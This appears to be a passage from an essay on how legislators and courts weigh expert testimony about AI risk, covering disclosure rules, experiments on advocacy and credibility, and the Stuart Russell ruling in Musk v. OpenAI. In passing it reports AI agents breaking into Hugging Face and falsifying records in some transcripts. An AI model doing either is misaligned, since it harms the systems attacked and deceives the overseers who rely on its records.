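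The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but never prescriptive. It assesses how fast the climate is changing and what different measures might achieve, but doesn't tell governments which to adopt. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown afterward but also lets them weaken sentences they dislike.

A group of governments started something similar for AI after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February. More than 100 experts contributed or advised, including nominees of 29 countries and three international organizations. China was among the countries, but the United States was not. The report does not make specific policy recommendations, and its advisory panel does not endorse any particular approach to regulation.

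Unlike the IPCC's government delegates, the advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. That protects the findings from a government that wants softer wording. It also makes them easier for a government to ignore, since its delegates never approved the text.

A report that makes no recommendations can still reflect values in its choice of what to cover. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. It leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered. The narrower scope was meant to complement a separate United Nations panel, which is a sensible reason, but a lawmaker who knew only the second edition could easily think that the omitted harms mattered less.

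Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is Rudner's problem applied to legislation. They don't say which mistake would be worse, so a senator who has read the report still has to decide.

Witnesses who openly make recommendations, such as Kokotajlo, provide policy advice that these reports don't. A senator voting on a bill needs to know whether a particular rule would work, and the expert who found the problem may have useful ideas about that. But the senator also has to consider whether the expert chose the facts to suit the rule. A committee can use both sources by checking the witness's testimony against the report.

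### Bengio as chair and campaigner

Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. When the second edition came out, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*). Any chair might say that about new evidence. Eight months later he went much further in an open letter to fellow researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", asked researchers to quit the companies building the most advanced AI, and rejected the argument that the United States must beat China. The following week he and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

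By then Bengio was also recruiting. In 2025 he had founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. It started with $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune (2025). In his October letter, Bengio wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million and that LawZero planned to secure billions more, but that it lacked time and "people like you". LawZero has no shareholders, but it will find money and staff more easily if governments and researchers believe that ordinary AI development is dangerous.

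In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, reviewed the climate panel, the IPCC, after critics accused its leaders of promoting particular policies. The reviewers warned that straying into advocacy could only hurt the panel's credibility. They also asked for a strict conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC adopted the next year. By that standard, Bengio should probably have given up either the chair or the campaign.

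There is a decent case for letting him keep both. His worries about AI were public before the first edition appeared, so nobody was deceived. More than 100 people worked on the second edition, and its senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is skeptical of predictions of AI catastrophe. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI read drafts. The report also carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the chair's views.

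As chair, Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, and he oversaw it from beginning to end. Reviewers can catch a false statement more easily than a slanted choice of subject, and the writers decide which of the reviewers' comments to accept. To show that Bengio's campaign affected the report, a critic would have to find a claim in it that is stronger than the cited research supports, or important contrary research that it omits. His October letter isn't evidence of either, because he published it eight months after the report. The next edition will be a harder case, since he will oversee it after publicly taking a side.

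Bengio wrote that before ChatGPT he had played down the dangers of AI through "motivated reasoning", because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He was an academic at the time, so a financial disclosure form would probably have revealed little of this. The same kind of reasoning could now lead him to overstate the dangers that LawZero exists to prevent.

### What House witnesses have to disclose

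Nongovernment witnesses before the US House must fill in a "Truth in Testimony" form, which has some odd gaps that its history explains. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Truth in Testimony*, 35 percent of congressional witnesses in 1995 were federal employees, and a third of the rest received government grants. Conservatives suspected that many witnesses were asking for more of the government funding they already relied on. Weinstein (1996) argued that disclosure would cause liberal advocacy groups to lose their claim to moral superiority. The House adopted a rule in 1997 that covered federal grants and contracts, and extended it in 2015 to payments from foreign governments.

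The current rule, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025), still focuses on public money.

| Interest | Must the witness disclose it? |
|---|---|
| Federal grants and contracts in the past 36 months | Yes, if related to the hearing |
| Payments from foreign governments in the past 36 months | Yes, if related to the hearing |
| A post such as director, officer or advisor of an organization with an interest in the subject | Yes |
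| Former jobs | Only through the attached curriculum vitae |
| Salary and shares | No |
| Private donors | No |

Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, filled in this form for a hearing in December 2025. He named Anthropic as the organization he represented. He reported no related federal or foreign money, and volunteered that Anthropic had unpaid agreements with American and British government institutes to test its models. The form had no place to state whether he owned Anthropic shares.

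Graham also had to decide what was "related" to his subject, which he described as cyber threats that use AI and a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic had disrupted. Five months earlier, the Defense Department had announced an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million for national security work. Graham may have been right to leave the agreement off the form, but a representative who relied on the form would not have known about it.

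A witness who testifies as an individual may have to disclose even less. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, Ramzanali (2025) gave his title as "Director of AI and Technology Policy" and wrote "self" for the entity he represented. His answers on the form don't name the organization where he was a director, though his attached curriculum vitae presumably did. The Senate Commerce Committee later identified his employer as the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, when he discussed federal testing of AI with Senator Maria Cantwell. Nothing suggests that he was hiding anything. But a spokesman for the House Rules Committee told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, that a witness invited as an individual need not disclose the employer's funding.

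POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* examined forms from 2016 to 2018, under an older version of the rule. About 77 percent of outside witnesses before the Armed Services Committee had no form online, though the committee said it had received some forms that it hadn't posted. Witnesses who broke the rule faced no penalty beyond possible criticism from a member on the House floor.

The Senate had no similar rule when POGO did its study. Senator Charles Grassley had complained about this in 2010, after learning that the economist Jonathan Gruber had advised Congress on health reform while under contract to the administration. Gruber replied that, as far as he could remember, nobody in Congress had asked him about government contracts. Disclosure can protect witnesses as well as expose them. Grassley pointed out in the Congressional Record (2010) that Gruber could have explained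 the relationship before testifying if senators had asked.

### Donors and former employers

Chris Painter testified to the Senate, but even the House form would not have covered the main questions about METR's interests. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. In September 2026 a writer on Substack alleged that METR had a conflict of interest because some of its funding traced back to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had given Anthropic shares to a nonprofit. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit.

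Even if money from those shares reached METR, that wouldn't show that any donor had influenced its findings. A donor who wanted Anthropic's shares to rise might welcome a harsh report on OpenAI, its main rival, but METR's investigators said they had worried about being too harsh. Senators could have asked Painter who funds METR and whether those donors own shares in AI companies, then decided for themselves how much it mattered.

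Former employees have interests too, and these can conflict. Kokotajlo told senators that he left OpenAI partly to "speak more freely". When he left in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take the shares. A former employee who still owns shares gains if the company does well, so criticizing it goes against their financial interest. But Kokotajlo now leads an organization known for its warnings, and reputation can matter to people as much as money.

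### Disclosing values or keeping quiet

Kevin Elliott, a philosopher of science, argues in *A Tapestry of Values* (2017) that scientists should be open about the values that influence their work. Listeners who know a witness's values can ask what someone with different values would have concluded from the same evidence. For example, when Bengio writes that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable, a senator who would accept a 1 percent risk for large enough benefits knows to consider Bengio's evidence separately from his conclusion. If Bengio had written only that AI is too dangerous, the senator might have mistaken a value judgment for a finding.

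Another philosopher, Stephen John, is less enthusiastic about openness. In *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), he argued that it can destroy trust that scientists deserve, because many people have an unrealistic picture of science. Someone who believes that good scientists have no values may reject a sound finding after learning that its author has some. Experiments can test whether audiences react this way to advocacy. If they do, a witness with solid evidence could be ignored for being candid about their values.

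People have used a similar argument against disclosing funding. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration asked commenters on a proposed rule to name their financial backers, senators led by Lamar Alexander warned of a "chilling effect". Techdirt (2014) ridiculed the idea that scientists would be too timid to name a sponsor. The ridicule seems fair if the request is only for a name, but some requests cover more than that.

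In 2015, public records showed that Willie Soon, a researcher who disputed mainstream climate science, had received more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel companies and their political allies (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2015). Representative Raúl Grijalva then wrote to seven universities about academics who had testified on climate change, asking for details of their funding, drafts of their testimony and related correspondence. He later admitted that asking for the correspondence was an overreach. One of the seven academics was Pielke, who said that constant attacks had already led him to move his academic work away from climate. Pielke had accepted much of mainstream climate science, supported a carbon tax and told Congress that he had no fossil fuel funding, so the request didn't affect only people who were hiding conflicts of interest.

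Disclosure can also be unfair when some witnesses disclose more than others. The Investigative Reporting Workshop found that what witnesses wrote on House forms varied widely, and warned that this could discourage those who disclose while others escape scrutiny. A committee can avoid much of this unfairness by asking every witness the same narrow questions about employers, shares and major funders, without asking for private correspondence.

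Silence about policy is easier to justify than silence about money. A witness who recommends nothing can be useful to senators of both parties, and avoids implying that expertise in computer science settles a question about acceptable risk. But silence has a drawback when the witness knows that a popular proposal wouldn't work. Coxon helped the New York City Council by saying that a kill switch was unlikely to be enough in the long run. If he had only described the danger, council members might have assumed their bill would deal with it.

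Witnesses can recommend a policy and still say which of their claims go beyond the evidence. Kokotajlo did part of this in September, when he called his 50 percent forecast a personal guess and said when his recommendations began. He didn't say how low that probability would have to be for him to stop asking for cuts in computing power. If he had, senators could have judged how much of the disagreement was about AI and how much was about acceptable risk.

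## Whether advocacy and pay make experts less believed

Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they expect people to trust them less if they do. Studies of this fear, mostly using fictional climate scientists, have usually found that advocacy reduces trust little or not at all unless it concerns an unpopular proposal or a political party. Taking a side may also change the expert's judgment. That is a separate question, because audiences can be wrong about whether an expert's judgment is sound or one-sided.

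### Six Facebook posts

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known experiment in 2017. They asked 1,235 Americans to read about Dave Wilson, a fictional scientist. Some participants read that he was a climate scientist, others that he was the chief meteorologist at a local television station. Each then read one of six Facebook posts, assigned at random, which Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, describes:

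1. A report that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million
2. Information about the risks and effects of climate change
3. The pros and cons of two policies
4. A call for action on climate change, without saying which action
5. A recommendation to limit carbon dioxide from power plants
6. A recommendation to build more nuclear power plants

Only the last post made people rate Wilson as less credible. Kotcher and colleagues noted that just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants in 2014, the year of the experiment. They suggested that readers may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear power. An AI witness could meet the same suspicion. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, whose organization evaluates AI models, recommended to the Senate that such models be independently evaluated.

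The experiment could have missed small losses of trust. If the groups were equal, about 206 people read each post, and comparing groups of that size will often miss a difference of less than about a quarter of a standard deviation. A Facebook post is also a mild form of advocacy. The researchers didn't test op-eds, rallies or statements by institutions, as Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* pointed out.

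One of Kotcher's co-authors listed further limits in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* None of the posts was openly partisan. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. As an older white man, he matched the stereotype of a scientist and may have had more freedom to advocate than a woman or nonwhite scientist would. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

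### Controversial proposals

Kotcher also worked on a larger experiment covering four topics, *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). In it, 2,453 American adults read an extract from a newspaper op-ed, again by a fictional Dr. Wilson. In one version he only described a danger. In the second he also proposed a law to warn the public about it, and in the third he proposed a more controversial law instead. On flu, the mild proposal was for signs about hand washing, and the controversial one would have required every American to get a flu shot each year.

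The table gives the change in Wilson's credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with the version that only described the danger.

| Topic | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 (not significant) | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 (not significant) |

A controversial proposal therefore reduced Wilson's credibility on one topic out of four and increased it on another. Controversy alone can't explain the flu result, because participants rated the controversial climate proposal nearly as controversial as compulsory flu shots (3.51 against 3.64 on a five-point scale). Perhaps people objected more to a law requiring them to have an injection. The researchers also found that their credibility scale mistakenly had eight buttons but only seven numbers,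 which makes the exact scores less reliable but probably affected every group alike.

If AI is similar, a witness who asks companies to report incidents probably risks little credibility. The effect of asking for a long halt to AI training is harder to predict, since the effects of controversial proposals in this experiment varied by topic.

### Honest but less objective

Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2021), in *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*, surveyed 884 German and American citizens and 1,107 climate scientists. About 70 percent of the Germans and 74 percent of the Americans thought climate scientists should advocate specific policies, although most citizens didn't want them to endorse climate protests. Open support for a policy made a scientist seem less objective, but not less honest or trustworthy.

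That distinction matters in a hearing because a senator who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is needs an objective witness more than a caring one. The credibility scale that Kotcher's and Beall's teams used averages nine ratings, three each for competence, integrity and goodwill, and doesn't measure objectivity directly. The goodwill ratings include how sensitive the scientist seems. An advocate could therefore gain on goodwill, lose on competence and end up with the same average.

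*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dutch experiment in which 996 people read one of two versions of a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. A professor only explained the effects in the neutral version, while in the other he told everyone to get rid of their tiles and said he had removed his own. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible overall, and the clearest difference was that they thought him more sensitive. Ratings of his expertise and competence were about the same in both versions.

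Hardly anyone feels strongly about garden tiles, so this experiment is weak evidence about advocacy on divisive subjects. Even on this subject, people who cared less about climate change tended to find the advocate less credible than the neutral professor, while people who cared more tended to prefer the advocate. The advocate's text was also more personal, which may itself have made him more likable. His text didn't make more readers feel they should do something about their gardens.

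An advocate's apparent motives matter too. Beall and colleagues describe earlier research in which people were more likely to trust speakers who seemed to be acting against their own interests. That could help Daniel Kokotajlo, who put his OpenAI shares at risk to stay free to criticize the company. Van Sebille and colleagues discuss other researchers' finding that climate scientists lost credibility when people learned that the scientists had large carbon footprints. The head of an AI company who warns about AI while building it may have a similar problem.

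The effect of advocacy on trust can also depend on what people expect of scientists. In another experiment that Beall and colleagues describe, a persuasive message increased trust among people who had learned that climate scientists generally try to persuade, but reduced it among people who thought scientists only try to inform. A witness who announces a recommendation, as Kokotajlo did, may therefore lose less trust than one who promises to avoid advocacy and then recommends something.

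Disclosing one's values seems riskier. Kevin Elliott, who favors disclosure, helped run two experiments on it. *Values in environmental research*, which reports them, concludes that scientists who acknowledge their values may seem less credible. But the effect depended partly on whether listeners shared the scientist's values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against those values. The results give some support to Stephen John's worry that openness can make people trust scientists less than they should. They also suggest that an AI enthusiast who reports a serious danger, or a longtime critic who reports that a model passed its tests, might be unusually persuasive.

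### *Nature* endorses a presidential candidate

Endorsing a politician can reduce trust much more than endorsing a policy does. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president over Donald Trump. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect on 4,260 Americans the following summer. A randomly chosen half read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covered the 3,885 people who preferred Biden or Trump.

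| Effect of reading about the endorsement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 standard deviations | +0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

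The endorsement also changed behavior. Participants could request articles about how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, and choose the source. Among Trump supporters, 37 percent of those who had read about the design asked for an article from *Nature*, compared with 23 percent of those who had read about the endorsement. The journal lost trust, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement improved anyone's opinion of Biden.

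Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by *Nature* very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had made one. An expert already known as a campaigner may therefore lose less trust by taking sides again.

The experiment can't show how much the real endorsement reduced trust, since many people never heard about it. Zhang also measured trust only once, immediately after people read the message, so the effect may have faded. The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election* describes a separate study that also found endorsements of Biden reduced trust in science, most of all among conservatives. People's stated willingness to follow health advice, such as wearing a mask, fell along with their trust.

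Zhang thinks his results differ from Kotcher's because telling people how to vote is a stronger form of advocacy than recommending a policy. Party loyalty may be a better explanation. A Trump supporter can disagree with a scientist about power plants without seeing the scientist as a political opponent, but that is harder once the scientist has endorsed Biden. The two experiments can't settle this, because they also differed in topic and in whether the advocate was a journal or an individual.

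Experts on AI have reason to be careful about which politicians they appear with. Only one Republican attended Bernie Sanders's briefing with Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, for example. Republicans who know the experts mainly through Sanders may discount their warnings, even though speaking at a senator's briefing is much less partisan than endorsing a candidate. An invitation from senators of both parties would reduce that risk.

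*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people published by Cologna's team in 2025, found that in most countries most people trust scientists and want them to take a larger part in policymaking. The researchers warned, however, that distrust among even a small minority could affect how governments use evidence. In Congress, one distrustful committee chair might have that effect.

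### Highly paid experts and mock jurors

Jurors may also distrust experts because of their fees. *The "Hired Gun" Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three experiments with mock jurors, people who judge a case as if they were on a jury. In the first two, participants neither liked nor believed experts who earned high fees and testified often. The same effect appeared in the third, where it was most likely when the testimony was hard to understand.

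The explanation is that jurors who can't follow the science fall back on shortcuts such as an expert's fee or credentials. Testimony about AI is often hard to follow, so a jury might give too much weight to the fee that Stuart Russell charged as an expert in *Musk v. OpenAI*. However, real jurors may make more effort to understand the evidence than mock jurors, whose verdicts don't affect anyone.

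Both sides' experts usually charge high fees, and a high fee doesn't make an opinion false, so jurors can't use fees to decide which side to believe. But jurors have some reason to be wary of hired experts in general. According to *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, federal judges and lawyers in one study said the most frequent problem with expert testimony was experts becoming advocates for the side that hired them.

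### Risk scores that favored the client

Lawyers look for experts who already agree with them, so judges and lawyers could have noticed such one-sidedness even if hiring never changed an expert's mind. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to assign experts to sides themselves. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues did this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013).

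Researchers recruited experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists by offering a two-day workshop on the tests used to evaluate sexually violent offenders. In return, the experts agreed to do some paid consulting, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The researchers then paid 108 of them to review the same files on four offenders, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Each expert scored every offender on two standard measures of risk.

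Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than those who thought they were working for the defense. The researchers called this adversarial allegiance. The gap was much larger on the more subjective of the two measures, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. Differences between the cases can't explain it, since everyone read the same files, and no lawyer had picked the experts for their opinions. In real trials, lawyers do pick them, so the gap could be wider.

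All of these experts were paid, so the difference came from the side they thought they were on. A juror who distrusts only the more expensive expert may therefore overlook that a lower-paid one could favor the client just as much.

Murrie and colleagues studied one kind of forensic work, and nobody cross-examined their experts. But their finding about subjective measures is worrying for testimony on AI. The forensic experts had established tests to follow, whereas no such test exists for the probability that AI will take over. An expert's loyalties could therefore influence that estimate more easily than a count of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

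The study of forensic experts does not show that campaigning has biased an expert such as Yoshua Bengio. The researchers assigned those experts a side, whereas Bengio chose his at least partly because of what he already believed about AI. Campaigning could still affect how he reads new evidence. *Exploring advocacy and activism of Dutch government climate researchers* (Koppelaar, van Eck and van Sebille, 2026) reports interviews with 14 researchers at government-funded institutes, one of whom feared that having a specific goal could make it harder to stay open to contrary evidence.

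One remedy is to keep experts from knowing which side hired them. An intermediary could give a forensic expert the files without saying who was paying. Similarly, evaluators could grade transcripts of AI agents' behavior without knowing which company built them. This wouldn't help with an expert who opposes or works for the industry as a whole, but it could reduce favoritism toward a particular company.

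### AI scientists and warnings of extinction

Americans have a lower opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* compares the three groups using surveys of a national panel between 2023 and 2025. Researchers affiliated with the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about credibility, prudence, bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. AI scientists scored worst overall, mainly because people thought their work was causing unintended consequences.

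That result may not hurt witnesses who warn about AI, because they warn about unintended consequences themselves. A person who distrusts the scientists building AI might trust Jacob Coxon more for resigning from Anthropic. The survey can't show whether this happens, since its questions were about AI scientists as a group.

People's opinions about AI scientists were also less political than their opinions about the other two groups. If that remains true, an AI expert may still be able to persuade people in both parties, and would have more to lose by joining one.

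None of the experiments on advocacy, pay or endorsements tested AI experts or used legislators as subjects. Legislators may react differently from the public. They often know a witness's position before the hearing, and may have invited the witness because of it, so a recommendation would surprise them less. But they have party positions to defend, which could make them quicker to dismiss an expert from the other side.

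The best experimental evidence on warnings about AI addresses a different question, whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased algorithms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. People read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about extinction, and those who read the catastrophic headlines remained concerned about present harms. The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, called this the first systematic evidence on the question.

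This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because a committee's time is limited. Rachel Leach's similar complaint was about senators. Even if a senator can worry about both extinction and discrimination, a committee that spends its only AI hearing of the year on rogue agents has to leave discrimination for another time.

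## What courts let experts say about AI risk

In a US federal trial, the judge decides whether an expert's opinion is admissible, meaning whether jurors may hear it, and the jurors then decide whether to believe it. To be admissible, an opinion must be relevant and reliable, and the risk of prejudicing the jury must not outweigh its value as proof. A forecast of human extinction can fail on any of these grounds. An expert may be able to give the same opinion in a different lawsuit if the judge excluded it as irrelevant, but needs better evidence first if the judge found it unreliable.

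### Testing a forecast of extinction

Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Whether a forecast of AI catastrophe is relevant therefore depends on what the parties dispute. If an AI company sued to overturn a safety law, the forecast might help show whether lawmakers had a good reason to pass it. Even an accurate forecast would be irrelevant in a suit over the company's failure to pay for its chips.

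Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. All good evidence hurts one side, so prejudice is "unfair" only when it could lead jurors to decide for an improper reason, usually an emotional one. A forecast of extinction is unusual because the jurors would be among the victims. A juror who fears for her children might want to punish an AI company regardless of whether it broke its promises to donors.

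Under Rule 403, the greater the harm an expert describes, the harder it is to admit a poorly supported estimate of its probability, because the estimate adds fear without adding much proof. This is almost the reverse of the consequence argument, in which the size of the harm makes up for a doubtful probability.

The reliability test comes from Rule 702 and *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Until then, many federal judges had asked only whether specialists generally accepted an expert's method. The Court told judges to examine the reasoning itself and suggested four questions as a flexible guide. In 1999 it extended this duty to experts who rely on experience instead of science. The table applies the four questions to a claim about something observed and to a forecast.

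| Question from *Daubert* | How many AI agents attacked Hugging Face | How likely AI is to cause extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test the claim? | Yes, by counting again from the transcripts | Not directly, though a forecaster's shorter-term predictions can be scored |
| Have other specialists reviewed it? | Three outside investigators examined OpenAI's records | Researchers have published surveys, but these report opinions |
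| What is the error rate? | Partly known, since agents had falsified some of the record in about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated | Unknown |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | Broadly | Many accept that there is some risk, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than 200 |

Since an amendment to Rule 702 took effect in December 2023, the side offering an expert must show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably. The drafters added this requirement because many judges had been admitting experts who relied on too little data and leaving opposing lawyers to challenge them in cross-examination. The amendment also made it clearer that an opinion must not claim more than the method supports, so a forecaster who used a respectable method could still fail the test by overstating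 the results.

The phrase "more likely than not" refers to the quality of the expert's reasoning, not the probability of extinction. A court could in principle admit a well-supported forecast of 5 percent, and should exclude an unsupported forecast of 90 percent.

### OpenAI's motion against Stuart Russell

In *Musk v. OpenAI*, the court had to apply these rules to a well-known AI expert. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission for profit. His lawyers hired Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had warned senators about AI in 2023, to explain the technology's risks to the jury.

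OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Stuart Russell's testimony. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, the motion called him a "prominent AI doomer" who had made a career of lectures about AI killing off humanity, and described his views as "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist". Of these words, only "speculative" is relevant to Rule 702, since an alarming view can still be correct. Russell's lectures could even have helped him, because when the *Daubert* case went back to a lower court, the judges counted it in an expert's favor to have formed an opinion before any lawyer called.

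The Midas Project, a civil society group that OpenAI had earlier served with a broad subpoena, accused the company of a double standard. It pointed out that Altman and Russell had signed the same statement in May 2023. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reprints the statement, which calls for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The group also cited Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely" bring about the end of the world.

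The criticism works better against the word "doomer" than against the legal argument. The 2023 statement makes a recommendation and contains no probability, so Altman could sign it and still think a particular percentage had no scientific basis. But it is hard to see how OpenAI can dismiss the subject as dystopian speculation when Russell raises it, given that Altman signed a statement calling it a global priority. OpenAI had also argued that fears of a race at the expense of safety were irrelevant to the case, although its own charter expresses that fear.

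Musk's lawyers might also have used Altman's words to show what OpenAI's leaders believed about the danger, without asking Russell how large it was. A party's own statements are not hearsay when the other side offers them against that party, but Rule 403 would still have applied to them.

### Three opinions in, one out

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California heard argument on March 13, 2026, and ruled on March 25 in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Russell had summarized his report in four opinions, and she considered each one separately.

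| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's main objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant | Allowed |
| Without more progress in understanding and controlling it, AI poses substantial risks | Irrelevant | Allowed |
| Companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks | Rests only on Russell's say-so and an anonymous news article | Allowed |
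| If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic | Speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

The judge found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years. OpenAI had objected that he offered no opinion about its own safety practices, but she replied that his testimony could still help jurors decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She also found that these opinions would not unfairly prejudice the jury against OpenAI, since Musk had started a for-profit AI company himself.

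Her reasoning on the third opinion was generous. She relied partly on Russell's long experience, but studying AI for fifty years doesn't by itself make someone an authority on what motivates investors. He also cited the huge private investments in AI, which are stronger support because they are evidence of an incentive that anyone can check.

The fourth opinion failed because of its risk figures. Local News Matters reported that at the March hearing, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 1 to 3 percent in each of the next ten years. The lawyer argued that this figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers answered that Russell had not quantified the risk and had cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that it existed.

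The arithmetic fits their account. A risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent over ten years, and 3 percent a year to about 26 percent. Those totals are close to Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent, so the yearly figures may have been other people's estimates spread over a decade.

Musk's side confirmed to the judge that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own. That probably spared him a difficult cross-examination, but it left nobody who could defend them. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that an expert can't be a mere "conduit" for what others have said out of court. She added that, to the extent the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value.

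In the March order, she objected to hearsay without analysis behind it, which is a problem with the basis of the opinion, and to the effect such numbers could have on a jury. She did not exclude catastrophe as irrelevant. Experts may rely on inadmissible information if others in their field would reasonably do so. But Rule 703 generally lets them reveal it to jurors only if its value in helping the jury evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. This test is stricter than Rule 403's and is hard to meet when the expert hasn't examined how others reached their figures.

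In his December 2025 deposition, Russell was asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction. He called it "the right question" and said it was very difficult, partly because people don't understand how AI systems work. He described the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25 percent as a best guess and said he didn't know where it came from, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

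He then made an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate being accurate. He thought people would accept a risk of about 1 in 100 million a year, and said that nothing he had heard from company leaders or other experts suggested the risk was close to that low. Even 1 percent a year would be a million times higher. This is a good case for making developers prove that their systems are safe, and a legislature could act on it. In Musk's lawsuit, it would have mattered only if the lack of proof helped show whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

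### An admissible estimate that the judge doubted

The same order shows that a court may admit an estimate even when nobody has used the method before. Musk's damages expert, the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value was due to Musk's contributions, which led him to a claim of $79 billion to $134 billion. The defendants called his method "made up" and the results "unverifiable". Gonzalez Rogers admitted the report, although Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026) reports that she found it "not particularly persuasive" at the March hearing.

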